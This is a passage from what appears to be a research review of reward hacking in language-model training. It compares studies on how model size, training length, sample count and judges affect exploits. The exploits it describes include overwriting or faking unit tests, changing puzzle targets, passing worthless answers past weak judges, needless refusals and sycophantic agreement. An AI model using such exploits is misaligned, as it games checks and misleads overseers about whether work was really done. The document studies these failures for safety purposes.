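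An example with invented numbers shows why stopping can increase the reward. Suppose nine cars are on the main road and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all ten travel at 26 metres per second and cover 3 kilometres in 115 seconds. If it stops, the other nine travel at 30 metres per second and arrive in 100 seconds. Stopping raises the average velocity from 26 to 27 metres per second, even though the tenth car never arrives.

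Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change a phase transition and warn that extrapolating from smaller models will not predict it. Even a tiny network can represent stopping, which requires only constant braking. Network size therefore probably affected which behaviour training found, not just which behaviours were possible.

In two of the other cases, it is less obvious that the larger network was cheating. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network tightened social-distancing rules earlier than a smaller one did. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which was good for health and the economy. Its true reward fell because that reward also includes the political cost of imposing restrictions before people see signs of infection.

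In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented. At those prices, the larger networks must have given more than 4,200 extra units for each visit avoided. A patient with good insurance might still prefer the larger network's treatment.

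In the Atari game Riverraid, a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies. The true reward was the game score, and one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks earned more of both rewards because they steered better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints. However, some agents exploited a simulator bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

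Another Atari result shows why network size and training time need separate tests. When the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, Pan and colleagues found that true reward did not fall as network size increased. But when they trained an agent for longer against what appears to be the same proxy, true reward rose at first and then fell.

All of these networks were trained from scratch, so adding parameters worked much like training for longer and helped the network get closer to the proxy's maximum. The experiments show that a larger network trained on a flawed objective can reach a worse solution, but they are weak evidence about the effect of swapping in a more capable pretrained model.

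### Two pretrained policies and one reward model

Gao and colleagues compared GPT-3 policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, optimizing both against the same 12-million-parameter proxy reward model. The larger policy began with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. The results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

They had expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner, but the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL distance. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost identical for the two policies. Under their reinforcement-learning law, the peak's position depends only on the ratio α/β. The larger policy gained less at the same distance, so both of its coefficients must be smaller by about the same factor. The law then implies that both policies would also lose their entire gain at almost the same distance.

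Comparing the policies at equal KL distance matters because the 6-billion-parameter policy had moved less in KL after the same number of training steps. Past the peak, a comparison at equal steps would have shown less overoptimization in the larger policy for that reason alone.

Gao and colleagues offer a Bayesian hypothesis. In the formula for the KL-penalized optimum, the reference policy π₀(y) acts as the prior and exp(r(y)/λ) acts as the evidence, which comes from the proxy and is the same for both policies. If extra parameters only make the prior a better imitation of the human demonstrations, the larger policy will start with better answers but will not optimize the proxy harder. Their runs used no KL penalty, so the argument relies on their finding that a penalty has the same effect as stopping early.

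This hypothesis could fail for a model whose prior contains more exploits as well as better answers. Gao and colleagues considered their policies too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and they suggest that such manipulation might coincide with phase changes that break the trends they measured. Two sizes are too few to detect such a phase change, and they acknowledge that a closer study might find trends they missed.

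### When the policy is also the proxy

Larger models overoptimized less in a related experiment. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL constraint and three training objectives. GPT-4 judged whether each summary was better than the one in the dataset.

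With the same constraint, the 1-billion-parameter model reached a much higher KL divergence, performed worse and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization and showed almost none with one of the objectives.

Part of the explanation may be that small models learn cruder patterns from the same data. These methods treat the change in an answer's log-probability as an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues found that this reward tracked the length of the answer much more closely in smaller models. They hypothesize that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features such as length, which can mislead it on unfamiliar answers.

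This experiment doesn't isolate the policy, however. The policy also serves as its own reward model, so a larger policy comes with a larger proxy. Gao and colleagues also found that larger proxies can be optimized further before gold reward falls, so one would expect a result close to this one.

### Errors that any model can exploit

Two studies from 2026 compare wider ranges of model sizes while keeping the scorer fixed. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts that a good answer should mention. A fairly weak model, GPT-4o-mini, decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as met. For evaluation, three stronger models judged the same criteria.

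The policies were Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training iterations apart and looked only at criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one. They defined the exploitation rate as the weighted share of these new credits that all three stronger judges rejected.

The exploitation rate started near 39% for all three policy sizes and rose by about 25 percentage points over training. All three policies ended with similar rewards from GPT-4o-mini, but the larger ones earned more from the stronger judges. The gap between GPT-4o-mini's reward and the stronger judges' reward must therefore have been smaller for the larger policies.

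These results are compatible because the exploitation rate is the share of new credits that are wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after training GPT-4o-mini credits each of two models with 600 out of 1,000 criteria. The smaller model started with 200 and gained 400, and the larger started with 400 and gained 200. If 64% of the new credits are wrong in both cases, the exploitation rates are equal, but the smaller model has 256 wrong credits from training and the larger has 128.

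Size probably had so little effect on the rate because the judge's errors took little skill to exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from their main runs with the 7-billion-parameter model. In 36% of them, the criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't state or didn't support, and in the rest it accepted content that was merely similar or on the same topic. These proportions hardly changed during training. The smallest policy could write such partly relevant answers as readily as the largest.

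Replacing the judge mattered much more than replacing the policy. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter policy against a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the exploitation rate on medical questions stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

Each configuration had only one run, and the larger policies trained for slightly fewer steps (450 for 14 billion parameters and 400 for 32 billion, against 475 for the smallest). The stronger judges' reward peaked at step 250 for the smallest policy, 200 for the middle one and 400, its last checkpoint, for the largest, so the peak did not move steadily with size. The peaks were also shallow, since picking the checkpoint that GPT-4o-mini scored highest would have lowered the stronger judges' reward by at most 1.8%.

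### When better judgment makes cheating less profitable

In the other 2026 study, larger models hacked less. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models, which accept images as well as text, at four sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. Each task paired an image with a question, and the model was supposed to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones.

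The simplest reward, R1, checks whether the task is labeled risky and whether the response contains a refusal phrase. On a risky task, refusing earns 3 points and answering loses 3. On a harmless one, answering earns 1.5 points and refusing loses 1.5. R1 also subtracts 0.01 points per word and makes a few smaller adjustments for repetition and very short responses. The second reward, R2, adds points for words that match a reference answer.

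The model isn't given the label, so it has to estimate the risk from the image and the question. If it assigns probability q to a task being risky, refusing earns 4.5q − 1.5 points on average and answering earns 1.5 − 4.5q, before the penalty for length. Refusing earns more when q is above one third. If a helpful answer is 100 words longer than a refusal, the threshold drops to about 22%.

Of the 649 training tasks with clear labels, 234 (36%) were risky. A model that couldn't tell harmless tasks from risky ones would therefore get the most reward by refusing everything, while one that could always tell them apart would get the most by refusing only the risky ones. Better judgment makes needless refusals less rewarding, which would explain why larger models produced fewer of them. Yao and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately from model size.

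To measure hacking, a much larger model flagged responses that refused needlessly, ignored the question or collapsed into a template. It also scored each response from 0 to 10, for comparison with the response the model being tested gave before reinforcement learning. The table gives the results on 320 test tasks with clear labels.

| Parameters | Hacking rate, R1 | Hacking rate, R2 | Responses that got worse, R2 | Mean change in score, R2 |
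|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 40.0% | +0.21 |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 35.3% | +0.48 |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 41.7% | +0.01 |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 26.4% | +0.22 |

Under R1, nearly all of the decline came between 2 and 8 billion parameters. The two largest models differ by about three responses out of 320. Under R2, the hacking rate fell steadily, but the change in score showed no clear trend.

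The largest model trained on R1 had the lowest hacking rate of the four, but 54.9% of its responses were worse than before training. R1 doesn't reward detail or accuracy, and its length penalty favors brief answers, so a capable model that stops refusing needlessly can still get the full reward for a short, vague answer.

The fall in the hacking rate may also partly reflect the experimental setup. Yao and colleagues used the same KL coefficient and number of training passes at every size, so they compared the models at an equal penalty, not an equal KL distance. In the previous section's calculation with three hypothetical base models, the best model cheated least at an equal penalty but most at an equal KL distance. Some of the responses flagged as hacking may also be only weak answers, since a small model can give a generic answer because it can't read the image.

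### Model size can change which algorithm is safest

Yao and colleagues also tested a reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for a response that merely contained "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for anything else, with deductions for long responses. The score did not depend on whether the task was risky. Every model could produce the sentence, and being better at the real task could not earn a higher score.

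They compared three training algorithms with this reward. All three sample a group of responses to each prompt and reinforce the better ones. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in the group. GRPO compares it with the average of the whole group and divides the difference by the spread of the rewards. DAPO, as used here, is a variant of GRPO that limits updates differently.

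| Algorithm | Hacking rate, 2 billion | Hacking rate, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% across sizes | 48–53% across sizes |
| RLOO | 67–68% across sizes | 67–68% across sizes |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 45.5% |

With the 2-billion-parameter model, DAPO had about the same hacking rate as RLOO and a much higher rate than GRPO. With the 8-billion-parameter model, DAPO had the lowest rate of the three. Changing the base model thus altered how readily DAPO reinforced the exploit, but had little effect on the other two algorithms. Yao and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models keep their responses more varied under DAPO's limits on updates.

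The measures again give different results for RLOO. Its hacking rate stayed flat, but the share of harmless tasks on which training made the response worse rose from 79.5% at 2 billion parameters to 86.1% at 8 billion. If a larger model gives better answers before training, learning to repeat a single sentence can make more of them worse.

### Where the model gets the idea

Reward hacking can differ more between model families than between model sizes. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight small models on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its solution in one file, but it can also change the puzzle's numbers or rewrite the test in a second file. The reward depends only on whether the test passes.

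Only two of the eight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The others got better at the puzzle. The general-purpose 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did not learn to cheat, so size does not explain the difference.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other models on o4-mini's solutions before starting reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and about 1.2% of these were cheats. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B now learned to cheat in 80% to 90% of their answers, while Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. This suggests that larger models are more susceptible, although Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

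A small model's resistance to cheating can depend on the examples it has seen. In a further experiment, Khalifa and colleagues used a smaller dataset of 2,000 solutions and raised the share of cheats to between 5% and 20%. Llama3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time at every share, though it started sooner when the share was higher. The model could already edit the files before it saw these examples. The demonstrations made it more likely to use the exploit at the start of training, and reinforcement learning then increased that probability.

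The two models that Khalifa and colleagues examined most closely also cheated in different ways. Qwen2.5-3B changed the target to match a sum it could calculate, while Qwen2.5-7B disabled the test. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the difference to demonstrations, because only the 7B model had seen o4-mini's cheats, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models attack the grader more directly.

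### Why the results point in different directions

The studies disagree partly because they increase different kinds of capability. Pan and colleagues' larger networks only had more capacity to learn from a flawed reward. The larger GPT-3 policy imitated human answers better. In the multimodal experiments, larger models were probably better at judging images and questions, the skill that made honest behaviour rewarding under R1.

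The skill that an exploit requires matters just as much. The pretrained models in these studies could cheat by giving an incomplete answer, refusing a question or editing a file, and even the smallest model could do all three. Extra capability could therefore increase honest success, but it was not needed for any of these exploits. The experiments provide little evidence about cheating that only a stronger model can carry out, such as the multi-step manipulation of timers in METR's examples.

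Conclusions about model size can depend on the outcome measured, even within a single experiment. In the rubric study, larger policies did no better on the exploitation rate but did better on the stronger judges' reward. In the multimodal study, larger models had a lower hacking rate under R2 but no consistent advantage in the change in score.

A developer choosing between two base models can estimate the two competing effects before any optimization by sampling answers from each model and counting correct answers and exploits. Detecting rare exploits takes many samples. If 3,000 answers contain none, the developer can be about 95% confident that the exploit rate is below 0.1%, but a rate just under that is still enough to spoil best-of-n at a few hundred samples. The count also misses any exploit that the model would learn only during training.

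## Experiments that vary two or more of the variables by design

An experiment that varies just one of model, amount of training and search breadth measures that variable's effect at a single setting of the other two. A crossed design tests every combination, so it can show whether extra training or wider search harms some models more than others.

Suppose model A is the model from the programming example, with 30% correct answers and 0.1% exploits. Model B is better at both, with 60% correct answers and 1% exploits. The table shows the true reward under best-of-n.

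| n | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.757 | 0.937 |
| 16 | 0.981 | 0.851 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.366 |

The more capable model, B, is the better choice at n = 4 but the worse one at n = 16, because going from 4 to 16 samples helps A and hurts B. This is a statistical interaction, and no experiment that fixes either the model or n can detect it. The multimodal experiments in the previous section found an interaction between model size and training algorithm, since DAPO led to less hacking than GRPO only with the larger model.

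### Changing the training settings one at a time

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems in 325 runs of GRPO. In most runs, the prompt mentioned a function called run_tests() that would evaluate the code, but did not include the function. A model could write its own run_tests(), and passing it earned the same reward as passing the real tests. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks.

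Their default setting used 16 answers per prompt, a random order of prompts and a learning rate of 0.00007. For the 4-billion-parameter model, they changed one of these at a time and ran each setting ten times. Reward hacking could start earlier when they sampled more answers per prompt or when they started with the easiest prompts, a common practice in training. They suggest that this order concentrates the hard prompts late in the run, when few honest solutions compete with the exploit.

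A lower learning rate seems to have prevented hacking from becoming dominant. At a learning rate of 0.00003, random halves of the ten runs had identical median onsets in every comparison. Deng and colleagues record the final step as the onset for any run that never reaches 50%, so most of these runs probably ended before reaching that threshold.

In the other seven settings, the medians of the two halves differed by 27% on average, although the runs within each setting were configured identically. The difference was 45% when the prompts that the model initially hacked least came first. With five runs per setting, a chance difference could therefore easily look like a moderate effect.

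Deng and colleagues also built a simulator, which provides evidence on whether model size changes how training works. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model to estimate how rewarding an answer to one prompt changes those probabilities on all the others. They then gave it the larger model's answer rates before training and predicted the onset for eight settings of that model. The predicted median onsets were off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted order of the settings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real one.

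An update rule learned on the small model worked for one nearly seven times as large. For this loophole, size may matter mostly because it affects how often a model solves or hacks each problem before training. But both models belong to the same family, and both were capable of the exploit.

Prompt order had a large effect, although it is not one of this report's three variables. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to pick four new orders, which in real runs delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders.

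### Answers per prompt are a search inside training

In GRPO, the number of answers per prompt works partly like n in best-of-n. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of containing an exploit, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance. Best-of-n would return the exploit to the user, whereas GRPO makes the exploit more likely in later samples.

GRPO's normalization strengthens the effect. If one answer in a group of G earns the reward and the rest earn nothing, the successful answer's score after normalization is √(G − 1), which is 3.9 for a group of 16 and 7.9 for a group of 64. Averaged over the group, the expected push towards an exploit of small probability p is about p√(G − 1), so quadrupling the group roughly doubles the push. This assumes that the model has almost no chance of solving the problem honestly. Otherwise, correct answers share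 the advantage.

Deng and colleagues kept 16 prompts per step, so going from 16 to 64 answers per prompt also raised the total from 256 to 1,024 answers per step. Their result combines the effects of wider search and more data per update. A cleaner test would compare 16 prompts with 16 answers each against 4 prompts with 64 answers each. If the exploit were equally likely on every prompt, both batches would have the same chance of containing it, and any difference would come mainly from the normalization.

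### Why frequent early hacking need not take over sooner

Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacks more before training does not necessarily reach the onset earlier, and that a model with little initial hacking could discover the exploit and amplify it quickly.

Failed attempts could explain part of this. Deng and colleagues count some failed attempts to fake the tests as hacks, and training does not reinforce an attempt that earns no reward. Wu and Tang (2026) observed such failures in a similar environment in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on LeetCode problems and let the models overwrite the test function.

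Many answers tried to replace the tests from the first step, but the models wrote tests that their own solutions could not pass, so these attempts earned little reward. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly went back to honest attempts. After that, they began replacing the tests with simple print statements that always pass, and hacking became dominant. The pattern appeared with five random seeds for each model.

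Wu and Tang then varied problem difficulty for both models, which makes a small crossed design, and found that the effect of easier problems depended on the model. With medium and hard problems, both models ended up hacking. With easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still returned to hacking.

A further test capped the number of correct answers per step that could contribute to the update, with caps from 50 down to 10. Lower caps made both models return to hacking sooner. The models, the problems and the loophole stayed the same, so the result supports the idea that training favours the exploit when reward from honest answers is scarce.

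### Predicting the first loophole before training

Switching base models changes both the rate of exploits and the rate of correct answers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) instead varied the exploit rate within a single model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They trained it on mathematics problems, with another language model judging whether each answer matched the reference.

Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues collected 14 kinds and measured how often each judge accepted a typical example of each. A flaw matters to training only if the model also produces the answer that triggers it. They therefore defined exposure as the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step:

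exposure = 256 × p × a

Here 256 is the number of answers sampled per step, p is the model's probability of producing the pattern before training, and a is the judge's probability of accepting it. A pattern that makes up 4% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1, while one that makes up 0.3% of answers and is accepted 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7.

Only 19 of the unmodified model's 174,760 answers matched one of these patterns. Lyu and colleagues raised the rates by briefly fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the fine-tuning data, and they rotated these shares across three versions so that every pattern appeared at every level.

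They crossed the three versions with four judges and two sets of problems, which gave 24 runs. Nine runs with three further judges and three without seeded patterns brought the number of main runs to 36. The untrained model solved 16.6% of the hard problems and 76.1% of the easy ones. Exploitation began when a pattern's share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

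This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first exploited pattern in 6 runs, and the model's rate of producing each pattern did so in 2. Doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began.

Lyu and colleagues recorded every exposure score before training, but they derived the timing rule from the main runs. They then tested further predictions in ten new runs. In four of these runs, they blocked one pattern with a fixed rule, as a developer might patch a known flaw. In three of the four, they correctly predicted which pattern the model would exploit next. In the fourth, the predicted pattern passed 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the model's average answer, so reinforcement gave it almost no advantage.

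In the other six runs, they seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. They chose each pair so that the pattern with higher exposure was lower on one of the two factors that make up exposure. In all six runs, they correctly predicted which exploit would appear first, and it appeared within the predicted range of steps.

These results do not contradict those of Deng and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues compared patterns competing under the same training settings and counted both how often an attempt occurs and how often it earns reward. Deng and colleagues compared starting models and training settings, and they counted hacking as having begun only once half of all answers were hacks.

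Exposure also does not predict which pattern dominates at the end of training. In three of the four runs that tested exposure against acceptance rate, the other seeded pattern later replaced the first one. Once an exploit fills most of a group, only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can gain an advantage. Patching the first loophole can therefore leave a more reliable one that the model may learn to exploit in later training.

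All 12 runs with exploitation used hard problems. In the first steps of training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones, so GRPO gave an accepted exploit about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems. If a more capable model finds more problems easy, the same exploit rate should do less damage in that model. This is an inference, because Lyu and colleagues trained a single model, and their easy and hard problems came from different sources.

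### The model's earlier training

A base model's training history can affect reward hacking as much as its size. In the Countdown puzzle, Qwen2.5-3B started cheating after reinforcement learning alone, while Qwen2.5-7B also needed fine-tuning on data that contained some cheats. The larger model then cheated in 96.3% of final answers, compared with 60.7% for the smaller one.

This comparison changes both the model's size and its fine-tuning, but Khalifa and colleagues ran other combinations that help separate the two. When they removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model hardly cheated, and its true reward reached about 0.78. The cheating therefore depended on the few cheats in the data, not on fine-tuning itself.

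Fine-tuning seems to have had the opposite effect on the smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. After fine-tuning on 2,000 solutions, 5% of them cheats, it levelled off at a cheating rate of about 19%. With 10% or 20% cheats, the rate was about 45% to 52%. All these rates are below the 60.7% it reached without any fine-tuning, perhaps because the honest solutions also taught it to solve the puzzle. The comparison between the two models is only rough, because their datasets differed in size and in their share of cheats.

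Earlier reinforcement learning can confound a comparison in the same way. Many recent models have trained against automatic checkers before a researcher receives them, and they may have learned to look for flaws in a checker or to avoid exploiting them. KL distance in the new experiment starts at zero for every model, so it does not measure the effect of this earlier training. If a small model without such training hacks less than a large model with it, the cause could be capability or the earlier optimization.

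Wu and Tang chose Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B partly to avoid this problem, because both predate the routine use of such training. As a check, they ran the same protocol on two Qwen3 models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Earlier reinforcement learning against checkers | Final hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | No | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 78.9% |
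| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 75.2% |

Earlier reinforcement learning had no clear effect on the final hacking rates. But by the end all four models hacked on most problems, so it is hard to tell from these rates which model started sooner. The final rates of the two models without earlier reinforcement learning differ by 21 points, and those of the two Qwen3 models by about 4, which suggests that the model family matters.

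How readily a model family hacks also varies between experiments. After fine-tuning on data with 1.2% cheats, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B cheated less than 20% of the time in the Countdown puzzle, but both hacked about 79% of the time in Wu and Tang's environment. Isolating the effect of size therefore requires several sizes within one family, plus a second family and a second loophole to check whether the result generalizes.

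### Model size and KL constraint together

The summarization experiment of Rafailov and colleagues comes closest to a full grid of capability and amount of optimization. It crosses three model sizes with seven strengths of KL constraint and three training objectives, for 63 combinations.

The grid varies model size and constraint strength rather than KL distance, and under the same constraint the smallest model reached a much larger KL distance than the others. Rafailov and colleagues plotted performance against the KL distance each model reached, which avoids mistaking the effect of a loose constraint for that of a poor model. They also saved four intermediate checkpoints. Under a weak constraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter model did best after about a quarter of the training data and got worse from then on, so even the largest model, which overoptimized less than the smallest, could train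 for too long.

Crossing the variables matters because a trend across pooled runs can come from model size alone. Rafailov and colleagues tested how accurately each trained model's implicit reward identified the preferred summary, and compared this accuracy with the quality of the summaries the model wrote. For one objective, IPO, the two seemed weakly related across all the runs, but the relationship disappeared within each model size. The trend came only from larger models being better at both. Similarly, a pooled comparison of hacking and training steps could show a relationship that comes only from developers training their larger models for longer.

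The experiment used no best-of-n sampling, so it cannot show whether wider search hurts some model sizes more than others. Changing the size also changed both the proxy and the policy.

### Sycophancy as a second case

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. It can be a form of reward hacking, because a reward model trained on human preferences may overrate agreement. It is useful here because researchers have measured it in models of many sizes, before and after post-training.

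Perez and colleagues (2022) did early work on both model size and RLHF. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), they found that large pretrained models already agree with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. A 2023 test by the blogger nostalgebraist, however, found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI's base models and clear agreement only in later instruction-tuned ones.

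Yao, Parihar and colleagues argue that the disagreement arises partly because studies count how often a model changes its answer. That count depends on both how strongly the user's claim influences the model and how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. They measured the two separately on multiple-choice questions. The gap is the initial difference in log-probability between the model's own answer and the one the user suggests, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that difference. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

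For example, suppose a base model gives 60% to the correct answer and 20% to the one the user suggests. The gap in log-probability is ln 3, or 1.1. If post-training raises the correct answer to 95% and lowers the other to 2%, the gap becomes 3.9. If the user's claim then shifts the gap by 1.5 toward the suggested answer in both models, only the base model's answer changes.

The study tested 13 checkpoints of 7 to 8 billion parameters from five lineages, each with a base model and at least one post-trained version. Post-training increased the models' leads by a factor of about 2 to 20. The base models already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to a claim from a stranger known to be unreliable, and the post-trained versions ranked the sources in nearly the same order.

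When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" without giving a reason, the base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than its base model did.

The effect of further training depended on the lineage. In OLMo-2, this behaviour increased with each stage of post-training. In Tülu-3, it was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference optimization then reduced it. Because the behaviour appeared before preference optimization began, optimization against a preference signal can't be its only source.

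Yao, Parihar and colleagues also compared larger base and post-trained models, up to 72 billion parameters. Size made little difference to how firmly base models held their answers, and post-training increased firmness by a similar factor at every size. Post-training therefore changed the influence of a claim in the prompt much more than size did. All these measurements are of single-letter answers to multiple-choice questions, so the results may not apply to longer answers or to models that reason before answering.

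### One reward, two ways to optimize it

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that KL-regularized training and best-of-n sampling against the same fixed reward both increase sycophancy when agreeing answers are overrepresented among the base model's high-scoring answers.

Their formula for training also explains why the effect should depend on the model. If a base model agrees with a false claim with probability p, a small amount of optimization changes that probability by about

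(1/λ) · p(1 − p) · D

where D is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones, and λ is the KL coefficient. With the same λ and D, a model with p = 0.5 moves about 25 times as far as one with p = 0.01. A model that is confident of the truth gives training little to amplify.

Crossed experiments are harder to interpret when the models start with different rates of agreeing. If agreeing and correcting answers have the same spread of rewards in both models, optimization multiplies the odds of agreeing, p/(1 − p), by the same factor in each. An analysis of rates would then show an interaction between model and training, while an analysis of odds would show none. Reporting both avoids mistaking a difference in starting rates for a difference in how the models respond to training.

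Shapira and colleagues tested their account with best-of-n. For each prompt containing a user's false belief, they scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Widening the search by increasing n made an instruction-tuned model more sycophantic on these prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

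### The designs side by side

| Study | What changed | What stayed fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Model size, answers per prompt, learning rate, prompt order | Algorithm, reward for each loophole | Rules learned on the 0.6-billion model predicted onset in the 4-billion one |
| Lyu and colleagues | Exploit rate, judge, problem difficulty | Base model, training settings | The highest-exposure pattern came first in 12 of 12 runs with exploitation |
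| Wu and Tang | Model, problem difficulty, cap on rewarded correct answers | Algorithm, loophole | Easier problems kept one model honest but not the other |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Model, fine-tuning data | Puzzle, reward | A few cheats in the data led a resistant model to cheat |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Model size, KL constraint, objective | Preference data, outside judge | The smallest model overoptimized soonest |
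| Yao, Parihar and colleagues | Training stage, lineage, and size in a separate check | Questions, wording of claims | Base models already weighed claims; post-training added giving in to objections |
| Shapira and colleagues | n, whether the reward favored agreement | Model sampled from | More samples raised or lowered sycophancy, depending on the reward |

### A full crossed design

None of the studies in the table crosses model, KL distance and n against one proxy. KL distance and n need testing together because people often sample several answers from a model that has already been trained against a similar score. The programming example suggests that the results can be bad. The table uses the KL-penalized optimum at 1/λ = 5 as the trained model.

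| Policy | Exploits at n = 1 | Correct at n = 1 | Exploits at n = 16 | Correct at n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1% | 30.0% | 1.6% | 98.1% |
| After training | 0.9% | 97.6% | 13.2% | 86.8% |

Training alone and best-of-16 alone both give excellent results, but combining them returns an exploit 13% of the time and does worse than either one. Testing each separately would not reveal this problem.

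A full experiment could use four model sizes from one family. None should have had reinforcement learning before, and all should get the same fine-tuning on data without cheats. The proxy, prompts and training algorithm would stay the same throughout, and a hidden test or a stronger judge would stand in for the true reward.

The researcher would first draw a large sample from each model to estimate its rates of correct answers and exploits. The researcher would then train each model against the proxy and save a checkpoint whenever it reached a chosen KL distance, such as 1, 3, 10 and 30 nats. Some models might never reach the largest distances, and the researcher should report this instead of dropping them.

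Varying n requires no extra training runs. Scoring 1,000 answers per prompt from the reference and from each checkpoint would give the results for every smaller n, as in the best-of-n experiments described earlier. For the combined method, KL distance should be measured from the original reference to the final selected answers, because adding the distances from training and sampling does not generally give the correct total.

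Training and repeated runs would use most of the compute. Deng and colleagues found differences between identical runs, so ten seeds per model would be a sensible minimum. On their figures, a run of the 4-billion-parameter model took about 49 GPU-hours and a run of the smaller one about 13, so ten seeds at both sizes would take about 620 GPU-hours. Larger models would take much more, and so would the second model family needed to check that the result is not specific to one family.

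The analysis would compare the models at equal KL distance, equal numbers of steps and equal n, since the earlier examples gave different rankings for each. It would also need to test whether differences remain after accounting for each model's starting rates. If they disappear, size matters only through what a model can do before training, and a developer could estimate much of the risk by sampling before training. If they remain, larger models respond differently to the same optimization, and those samples would miss part of the risk.

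## What comparisons between released models can show

Most public figures on reward hacking come from released models such as GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. Evaluators give several models the same tasks and count the exploits. The figures describe systems that people use, unlike most controlled experiments on small models. But evaluators don't choose how the models differ, and the models usually differ in several ways at once.

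A newer model may come from a larger pretraining run, which makes it more capable from the start. Its developer may have used more reinforcement learning, or a different kind, such as program-based checkers instead of a reward model. The training environments may contain different loopholes. Safety training may have taught one model to avoid cheating. The models may also have different default settings for reasoning effort, which controls how long a model thinks before it answers.

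These differences can cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model exploits the scorer in 1% of its runs. In its successor, better coding makes attempts succeed five times as often, reinforcement learning makes attempts four times as frequent, and safety training cuts attempts by a factor of twenty. The successor's rate is also 1%. An evaluator might conclude that neither capability nor reinforcement learning matters, although both had large effects.

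### One pretrained model, two kinds of post-training

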